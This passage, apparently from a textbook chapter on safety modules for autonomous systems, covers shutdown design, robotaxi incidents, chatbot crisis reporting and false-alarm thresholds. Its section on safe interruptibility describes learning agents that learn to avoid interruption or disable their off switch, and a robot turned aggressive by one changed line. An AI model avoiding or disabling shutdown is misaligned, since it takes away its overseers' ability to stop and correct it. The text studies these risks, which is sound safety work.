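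The usual solution is to give each request a unique number, so the payment service ignores a request it has already carried out. This works well with ordinary software, because a retry is an exact copy. But a language model writes its request anew each time, as Wang and colleagues point out, and may change the wording or the amount. If the system derives the number from the text of the request, the service will treat a changed retry as a new payment. The software around the model therefore has to assign the number before the first attempt and keep it somewhere a rollback doesn't erase.

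Postponing the irreversible step is often easier. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that holding an agent's external actions until a check is complete reduces irreversible mistakes. For the database, that means deleting the old copy only after the new server has passed its tests. A monitor can enforce this order with only the power to block, and if it wrongly refuses the restore command, the website stays up.

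## Shutdown as a safety action

Shutdown is the simplest power an initiating module can have. Unlike a module that repairs damage, which has to select the right repair for the situation, a shutdown module has a single action that it can take at any time, so it only has to determine when to act. Its designers still have to decide what triggers the stop, how the order reaches the motors or the processor, what state the system ends up in, and who may restart it.

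### From trigger to restart

The trigger can be a person pressing a button, a monitor that detects danger, or the loss of a *heartbeat*, a short message sent to the machine at regular intervals, for instance by a remote operator. A remote stop button works only if its signal gets through, whereas the loss of a heartbeat also stops the machine when the operator's computer crashes or a cable is cut at their end.

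The designer has to choose how long the machine waits after the last heartbeat before it begins to stop. The car from the earlier sections needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s if it brakes at once. If it waits 0.3 seconds, it needs 39.3 metres in total. If it waits 2 seconds, the total rises to 73.3 metres, but a brief gap in radio coverage no longer stops it. However long the wait, a failure of the mobile network would stop every car that depends on it at about the same time.

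The stop order also needs its own route to the brakes or the power supply, because the policy's software might not carry out an order sent through it. Cutting the power is the most dependable method because nothing has to work afterwards. A controlled stop needs working sensors, steering and brakes, so the fault that triggered the stop may also prevent it. Designers can combine the two by trying a controlled stop first and cutting the power if the machine hasn't stopped within a set time.

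Some machines are safe once they have stopped, and others have to keep working.

| System | What happens if someone cuts the power | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill | The belt slows and the runner steps off | None needed |
| Driverless car in traffic | It rolls on without steering, or blocks a lane | Drive to a safe place and stop there |
| Aircraft in flight | It loses thrust and has to come down | Let a backup controller fly it |
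| Hospital ventilator | The patient gets no more air from it | Switch to a backup machine and call staff |

A shutdown is a fallback policy with a single action, and its safe set contains the states from which that action ends harmlessly. Cutting a treadmill's power is safe from nearly every state, whereas cutting an airliner's engines is not safe from any state in flight over the ocean.

With an aircraft or a ventilator, it matters whether "shutdown" means stopping the policy or stopping the machine. Staff can disconnect the software that adjusts a ventilator and leave the ventilator running at a fixed setting.

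A person usually has to restart the system, because whatever triggered the stop may still be there. A module that restarted it automatically would need to confirm that the danger had passed, as a backup controller does before it returns control to the policy.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car falls between the treadmill and the aircraft. It can stop safely in some places but not others, so it may have to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. Engineers call the state it should reach a *minimal risk condition*.

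The German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Road Traffic Act) defines a minimal risk condition as one in which the car brings itself to a standstill in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic, to protect passengers and everyone else as far as possible. The German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* gives stopping at the edge of the road as an example.

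Under the Act, a driverless car must enter this condition by itself if:

- it could continue only by breaking traffic law,
- it reaches the limits of its abilities or of its approved area,
- a technical fault impairs its driving,
- its radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to it,
- a passenger or the *technical supervisor*, a person who oversees the car remotely, deactivates it, or
- the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

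In the last case, the car blocks a human's order. The Act also specifies what the car does instead, so the block has a defined default action.

If the car has stopped because it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry might suggest crossing a solid line. The supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also contact the passengers immediately whenever a car enters the minimal risk condition.

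### The Cruise robotaxi that moved after stopping

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over while the woman was on the ground in front of it. The car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and left her trapped and seriously injured, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident* reports.

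Pulling over was meant to reduce the risk and disruption that follow a crash, but this car had already stopped, and if it had stayed there, it would not have dragged the woman. A module that could only cut the power would have done better here, but it would also leave a car standing in fast traffic after a real side impact. Whether the car moves or stays depends on how the monitor classifies the collision. A cautious design could require the car to stay still unless it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or in front of it.

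Cruise changed its collision software and reported that the updated car would have stayed where it was. It also estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have such a collision about every 10 months at the higher rate and about every eight years at the lower. Ordinary road tests could easily miss a fault this rare. Cruise needed about three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data to assess it.

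Cruise suspended driverless operation on 26 October and promised to install the update in its driverless cars before they returned to the road. The recall covered 950 units of the software.

### The Waymo robotaxis that stayed where they were

Staying still would have been right for the Cruise car, but it caused problems in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a confirmation check to make sure it is choosing the safest action. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

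The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

Some cars waited where they blocked traffic. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000, so the SFCTA count may include some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases,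 someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. Many of the cars had failed to make this kind of controlled stop on their own.

It was often reasonable for a single car to stop and ask for help. The harm came from hundreds of cars doing so for the same reason on the same day, which a monitor that checks one car at a time can't take into account. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets may have required freeing them in the right order.

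Smith also says the cars may have lost contact with the remote staff. Axios reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Hiring more staff would shorten the backlog but would not help a car that can't reach them.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. On this view, a car that waits in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4. Level 3 relies on a human to take over, while a level 4 car must reach safety by itself.

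Waymo's main technical change is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. Fewer cars should then stop, but more decisions are left to each car's software. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car. Without that figure, the city can't easily estimate how large an emergency the system could handle.

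### How stops can change what a policy learns

Repeatedly stopping a policy that is still learning can teach it to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have the boxes brought in. For the same reason, a robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

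Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and not as part of its task. After a history h, the robot takes action a with probability

θI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) · π(a | h).

Here π is the policy the robot is learning, and π_INT is the behaviour the interruption imposes, such as standing still. I(h) indicates whether an interruption has been triggered, and θ is the probability that the trigger takes effect. A policy is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to do the original task as well as possible, as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

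Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a″).

In these formulas, s′ is the next state, a″ is the action the robot actually takes there, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a shutdown is worth 0. Q-learning uses the best available action, so it counts 1 whatever the weather. Sarsa counts 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, or 0.5 on average. If γ is close to 1, Q-learning still sends the robot outside, while Sarsa keeps it indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's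 own policy instead of the one the interruption forced.

The guarantee requires that the button sometimes have no effect early in training. A robot that always stops at the same point never learns what lies beyond it, so θ has to start below 1 and rise towards 1 over time. An unreliable button is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot near a cliff. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover cases where damage is permanent.

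Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to earlier arguments that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lose reward. The proof shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but it gives no assurance about any actual system because no real computer could run this agent.

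They left open whether the same could be done for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test. The agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted on one tile, but it earns the highest reward by stepping on a button that disables the interruption. Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions, but Sarsa and *policy gradient* (a direct method) are not, though a simple modification sometimes helps. This limits what the original result implies for language models, which developers commonly train with policy-gradient methods.

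*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several agents that learn at the same time. Interrupting one agent can also affect the others. For instance, a stopped car changes what the cars behind it experience.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it continues to collect reward. Interruption then doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so it has no incentive to avoid being interrupted. But the method depends on the agent mistaking the simulation for the real world, which is a weak basis for controlling a capable system.

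Indifference to being stopped can also be a drawback. A robot that plans as though it will never be stopped has no reason to put down a heavy box before its nightly shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

### Legal duties to provide a stop function

Germany's Road Traffic Act already requires that the technical supervisor or a passenger be able to deactivate a driverless car at any time ("jederzeit durch die Technische Aufsicht oder durch Fahrzeuginsassen deaktiviert zu werden"). It also requires the car to bring itself into the minimal risk condition after it is deactivated.

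The EU's AI Act contains a broader duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The article requires this "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't define a safe state, which will differ between products and may take more than stopping, since a lift that stops between floors traps its passengers.

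The Act is in force, but this duty doesn't apply yet. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act itself lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts.

In China, rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 19 requires that users have a convenient way to exit, such as a button or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider "must promptly cease the service" and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. A provider can meet this duty most reliably by handling the keyword outside the language model, so that the model cannot generate another reply.

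American lawmakers have proposed similar duties. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most expensive models from running and to cut off users' access. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system, and weigh the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical infrastructure.

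MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an early version of a Montana bill would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The enacted text, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a risk management policy instead. The dropped requirement suited systems that have to keep working, because operators could have stopped the AI without stopping the power station or waterworks. It would also have obliged them to keep enough trained staff to run the plant by hand.

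## Modules that start a rescue

Most safety modules guard against harm that the policy itself would cause. A few designers have built modules for dangers the policy didn't cause, such as a person walking towards a hole or a chatbot user who is thinking about suicide. There is no harmful proposal to block, so the module has to start an action itself.

### A governor for weapons

Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an *ethical governor* for armed robots and demonstrated it in 2009 on a simulated drone. In the demonstration, the drone's controller proposed firing at every enemy target it identified. Before a weapon fires, the governor checks the proposed attack against prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war (such as the ban on attacking hospitals), and obligations from the mission's orders (such as an order to attack enemy convoys). It allows the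 attack only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise, the drone continues its mission without firing.

In one simulation, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral. The governor withheld permission to attack because the rules protect cemeteries as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack but chose a release point for the bomb that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still have died.

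As the convoy case shows, the governor can make an attack less destructive as well as forbid it. But it can only respond to an attack that the controller has proposed. If somebody else were endangering a civilian near the drone, the governor would have nothing to block. Its default action, holding fire, is usually safe for the people on the ground, but may not be safe for soldiers who are counting on the drone for protection.

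### A robot that gets in the way

The roboticist Alan Winfield's *consequence engine* can send a robot into danger to protect someone else. As Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe it, the engine is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It models the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and selects an action as follows:

1. It takes in the current position and heading of the robot and the person, and the location of any hazard.
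2. It goes through the robot's possible next actions, including standing still.
3. For each action, it simulates what would happen to the robot and to the person.
4. It gives each of them a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
5. If the person's score is the same whatever the robot does, it selects the actions that are safe for the robot.
6. If the person's score differs between actions, it selects the action with the lowest one, even if that puts the robot at risk.
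7. It passes the result to the controller and starts again.

Winfield and colleagues give an example in which a person is about to walk into a hole and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole, and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
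| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, and the person falls in |

The person's scores differ, so step 6 applies and the robot goes right. A filter that checked only the robot's safety would have let it stand still. A strict ban on touching people, which many designers would want, would have blocked the only action that helps.

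The rescue depends on the score for standing still. The consequence engine simulates this default action like any other, and in the simulation the person falls.

An article on the robotics website Robohub describes the engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions and tells the robot "what not to do". In the hole example, the engine rejects three of the four actions, which has the same effect as ordering the fourth. Blocking could have the same effect with the cruise control.

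The rule gives the person strict priority. If an action would lower her score from 1 to 0 but destroy the robot, the engine would still select it. If she will fall in no matter what the robot does, every action gives her the same score, and the engine selects the one that is safest for the robot.

### One robot in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres wide that A could sense but H could not. H drove straight towards the hole but turned away from obstacles, so A could save H by getting in its way.

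The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine repeated its calculation every half second. With each simulation covering the next 10 seconds, it could test

0.5 × 600 / 10 = 30 actions

in each round. The actions were points on a grid around the hole and A's goal, to which A could drive. With so many of them, Winfield and colleagues needed a formula for the scores. It adds up two attractions. One draws A towards its goal. The other is stronger, draws A towards a robot in danger, and is zero when the simulation shows no danger.

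In the first trial, A was alone and always drove round the hole. In the second, A set out for its goal but left its path when the engine predicted that H would fall in. It turned H away and then continued to the goal. A saved H every time, but Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs for either trial.

The third trial added another robot, H2, which headed for the hole from the same distance as H. In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

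A failed because the two dangers were equal. The scores favoured neither H nor H2, so A tried to reach both at once and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes one such run as having "really great dithering". The engine also keeps no memory of its previous round. Starting afresh is normally useful because it corrects simulation errors as A gets closer, but it also means that nothing keeps A heading for the robot it was approaching half a second earlier.

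Chance usually broke the tie. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other, and A set off. After turning one robot away, A occasionally had time to reach the second.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2 but decided not to, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not an engineering one. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide alone whether a robot saves a child or an adult, but it is a weaker reason to leave out a coin toss. In 14 runs the robot lost both H and H2 when it might have saved one, and it is hard to think of an ethical view on which losing both is better. A latch like the ones in backup controllers would also have helped, by keeping the robot on its first choice until the rescue succeeded or failed.

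The experiment was easier than a real rescue. The simulation ran on a laptop, and an external tracking system supplied the positions. A assumed that H would continue in a straight line, which was nearly true. H turned aside whenever A got close, whereas a person looking at her phone might walk into the robot or step around it and fall in anyway.

Later projects extended the design. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) used model checking, an exhaustive search through a program's possible states, to verify that a model of the engine chooses actions that keep people from harm when it can. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) moved the design to a humanoid robot, which protected a second humanoid in four experiments.

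### Whose outcome the robot counts

A module that can predict what will hurt someone can also be used to hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a robot that helps a player choose the right button. For each of its five possible actions, the robot predicts whether it or the player will get a reward. It waves its arms and points out the correct button if the player moves towards the wrong one, and doesn't interfere if the player is already going to the right one.

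Changing one line of code was enough to make this robot competitive or even aggressive. The original version already predicted how each action would affect the player, so the change only altered how the robot valued those effects and required no new sensors or better predictions. In the hole example, an engine that preferred high danger scores for the person would rule out going right, the only action that saves her.

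Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent this kind of misuse and that preventing it requires laws and oversight. Their result also shows how a rescue module differs from Arkin's governor. If someone reversed the governor's rules, it would let unlawful attacks through, but only those the controller proposed. A reversed rescue module can itself look for ways to do harm.

The early rescue robots also avoided the privacy problem that is central to chatbots, because getting between a person and a hole reveals nothing about her. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* first ranks individuals and then outcomes, and acknowledges that this is too simple for robots in the home, where a duty to report a danger may conflict with someone's privacy.

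### What a chatbot can do for a user in crisis

A chatbot can't physically stop a user who writes about suicide or about killing someone, but the company behind it can respond in several ways, each more far-reaching than the last.

| Response | Who learns of the danger | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | Nobody new | The user has to call |
| Switch to another model | Nobody new | The user has to accept its advice |
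| Alert a parent or chosen contact | One person the user knows | That person has to see the message and respond |
| Call the police | The authorities | Officers have to find the user and judge the danger |

Showing a helpline is the most common response. ChatGPT displays local crisis services and urges the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In December 2025, Anthropic described a similar feature for its Claude app. When a classifier detects signs of suicide risk, the app shows a banner with sources of human help. A company can show the banner often because a mistaken one only briefly annoys the user, but it does little for a person who has already decided not to call.

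Switching a conversation to another model does not alert anyone else. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends more time working out its reply. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. People in a crisis may well have long conversations, so switching is most useful if the second model's safeguards remain more reliable in them.

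An alert to another person needs more preparation. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one *trusted contact* in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The user invites an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
3. ChatGPT informs the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
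4. Trained reviewers read the exchange, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It contains nothing from the chat.

The procedure respects the user in ways that a call to the police does not: the user has agreed to it in advance, has chosen who will know, and hears about the alert first. But an hour is a long wait for someone who has already taken an overdose. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns users that the feature is "not an emergency service", and its sample alert tells the contact that the system may have misread the conversation.

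Teenagers have less say. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can't read the chats, but OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message and push notification if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. This works well when the parent can help, but the alert could make things worse if the parent is the reason for the distress.

OpenAI has a separate process for threats to other people, which can lead it to notify the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that classifiers and other software flag a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. They may dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. A user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a time to meet this standard.

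### What California requires

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates *companion chatbots*, systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes bots that only handle customer service. A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish the procedure on its website.

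The law therefore requires both blocking harmful replies and adding something the user may not have asked for. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 requires only the most limited response, showing the user a crisis helpline. A company can comply without alerting a parent, a friend or the police. The law's crisis provisions cover suicide and self-harm but not threats to others. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but these figures won't show how many people called the helpline or whether it helped.

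### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She died at the scene, apparently by suicide. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, an automated system detected a user's account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company shut down the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect her second account. The company found that account only after her name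 had become public, and then gave it to the police.

The ban was a block that removed the user's access to ChatGPT for a while. It did not prevent her from acting or alert anyone who could have stopped her. The company may also have lost its best way of seeing the danger, since it did not notice the second account.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals "several months ago" and no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. If the change came before the shooting, checking old bans against the new criteria might have led to a report in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later promised to review accounts that the company had already flagged (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026, *OpenAI’s Bid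 to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*). He also apologised to the town for the failure to report the account.

Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI in California. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), they allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled the team to protect OpenAI's reputation. They also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and rejected the claim that the people who make these decisions don't prioritise safety.

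British Columbia filed its own suit in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI has asked for dozens of the earlier claims to be dismissed, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them because many witnesses and records are there.

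Some of the disagreement may only be about whether the company's threshold for alerting the police was reasonable and honestly applied. The Logic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees discussed alerting the police and that the company decided the messages fell short of its threshold. Staff could have recommended a call while their superiors concluded that the threshold wasn't met. Nobody can know what a call would have achieved. Police might have visited the user and found a reason to act, or found nothing and closed the file months before the attack.

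The chats could change the case, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province. According to The Canadian Press (2026), an article published in late September reported alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, and the province's attorney general said she was shocked. If the article is accurate, a filter should have blocked the reply, and a reviewer might have reported the user.

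### The argument over reporting

The case for reporting is strongest once a trained person has read the conversation and found a real plan to hurt someone. The possible victims don't know they are in danger, so they can't protect themselves, and they never agreed to put the user's privacy before their lives. Banning the user protects the company's product more than it protects the possible victims.

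박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that in March a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she visited and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI's reviewers informed the FBI, which passed the information to local police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, the first two with an electronic tag. His lawyer said that he owned no guns, so it is uncertain how close he was to carrying out the plan. OpenAI's report is still a good example of a justified one, because the threat was specific, the woman was identifiable and a court accepted the case.

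Privacy is the most obvious objection. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, the police can get a user's data only through valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. When the company itself initiates a report, no judge reviews it before it reaches the police. Such reports will remain an exception only if the company keeps to the ordinary meaning of "emergency", and outsiders have little means of checking that it does.

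Reports can also be wrong. A novelist may describe a murder in detail, and an angry teenager may write threats with no intention of carrying them out. Mistakenly sending armed officers to someone's home can be dangerous, especially if that person is in a mental health crisis. A reviewer should therefore be more certain before choosing a response that could do more harm to an innocent person, and a helpline referral needs much less evidence than a police visit.

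Users who fear being reported may also stop asking for help, or may run an open model on a home computer, where no reviewer will see the conversation and no helpline may appear. How often this happens is hard to measure, because people who stay silent leave no record. The risk is probably greatest for suicidal users, who may have nobody else they are willing to tell. This is a good argument for OpenAI's current policy of responding to self-harm with helplines and contacts the user has chosen, and involving the police only for threats to others.

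Human review is the weak point of every response beyond the helpline and the model switch. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. When there is a backlog, the module detects the danger but the response comes too late, as happened with Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Removing the reviewers would speed up alerts but also send out every mistake the software makes.

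Who should write the rules is also unsettled. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canada's government to bring chatbots under its planned law on online harms. Bélisle-Pipon argues that Altman's promises to Canadian ministers, including direct reports to the RCMP, have replaced government oversight. The promises may well be good, but a company can change its own threshold without telling anyone, as the uncertainty over when OpenAI last changed its own shows.

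OpenAI has since extended its blocking and its reporting. On 30 October 2026 it announced stricter limits on what ChatGPT tells users of any age about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. Ending a conversation has the same weakness as the June 2025 ban unless someone also considers what the user might do next.

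The company also disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge whether the threshold is right, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the reviewers read, how many reports led the police to a real danger, and how many users attacked someone after reviewers decided not to report them. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

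## False alarms, faulty sensors and misuse

The more harm a mistaken intervention would do, the stronger the evidence a module needs before it acts. The same is true of reports to the police.

### How likely harm must be

Let p be the probability that harm is coming. If it is, intervening avoids harm worth B. If it isn't, the intervention was a mistake and costs C. On average, intervening gains

pB − (1 − p)C,

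which is positive when

p > C / (C + B).

Doctors use the same reasoning when they are unsure of a diagnosis, because a treatment that helps a sick patient may injure a healthy one. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between.

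Suppose a correct intervention avoids harm worth 100.

| Intervention | Cost if it was a mistake | Justified when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | 1 | 1.0% |
| Shut the system down | 10 | 9.1% |
| Start a rescue | 30 | 23.1% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If the harm were valued at 10,000, the same rescue would be justified at any probability above 0.3%. This is why a car should brake hard even on weak evidence of a pedestrian.

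B must count only the harm that the intervention prevents. If the rescue works only half the time, B falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 37.5%. If the danger doesn't come from the policy, as with the person walking towards a hole, a block prevents no harm, so B is zero and no amount of evidence justifies blocking.

### Why most alarms can be false

Now take a detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. In a million actions, the detector produces the following alarms:

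| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | About 5,000 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms (1.9%) are real. The detector correctly classifies 99.5% of harmless actions, but there are so many harmless actions that the other 0.5% produce about 5,000 false alarms.

This detector is accurate enough to justify blocking every action it flags, but far from accurate enough to justify starting a rescue at every alarm. Blocking avoids harm worth 9,500 and costs about 5,000. Starting rescues avoids the same harm but costs about 150,000. To make the rescues worthwhile, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.03%.

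Alternatively, they could add a second check. If another detector with the same error rates reviews each alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, about 90 real alarms and 25 false ones remain. That makes 78% of the alarms real, which is more than enough to justify a rescue. OpenAI's human reviewers provide this second check before an alert goes to a trusted contact or the police. The F-16's ground collision system gets better evidence by waiting until an attentive pilot would have pulled up.

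The share of real alarms also depends on how common harmful actions are where the detector runs. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, about 66% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A published false alarm rate is therefore not enough to decide how much power a module should have. For example, the share of correct refusals by Claude's filter can't be calculated from its 0.05% refusal rate alone.

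### Voting among sensors

Engineers can also reduce errors by using several sensors and following the majority. Suppose each of three sensors raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no danger, and misses 1% of real dangers. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

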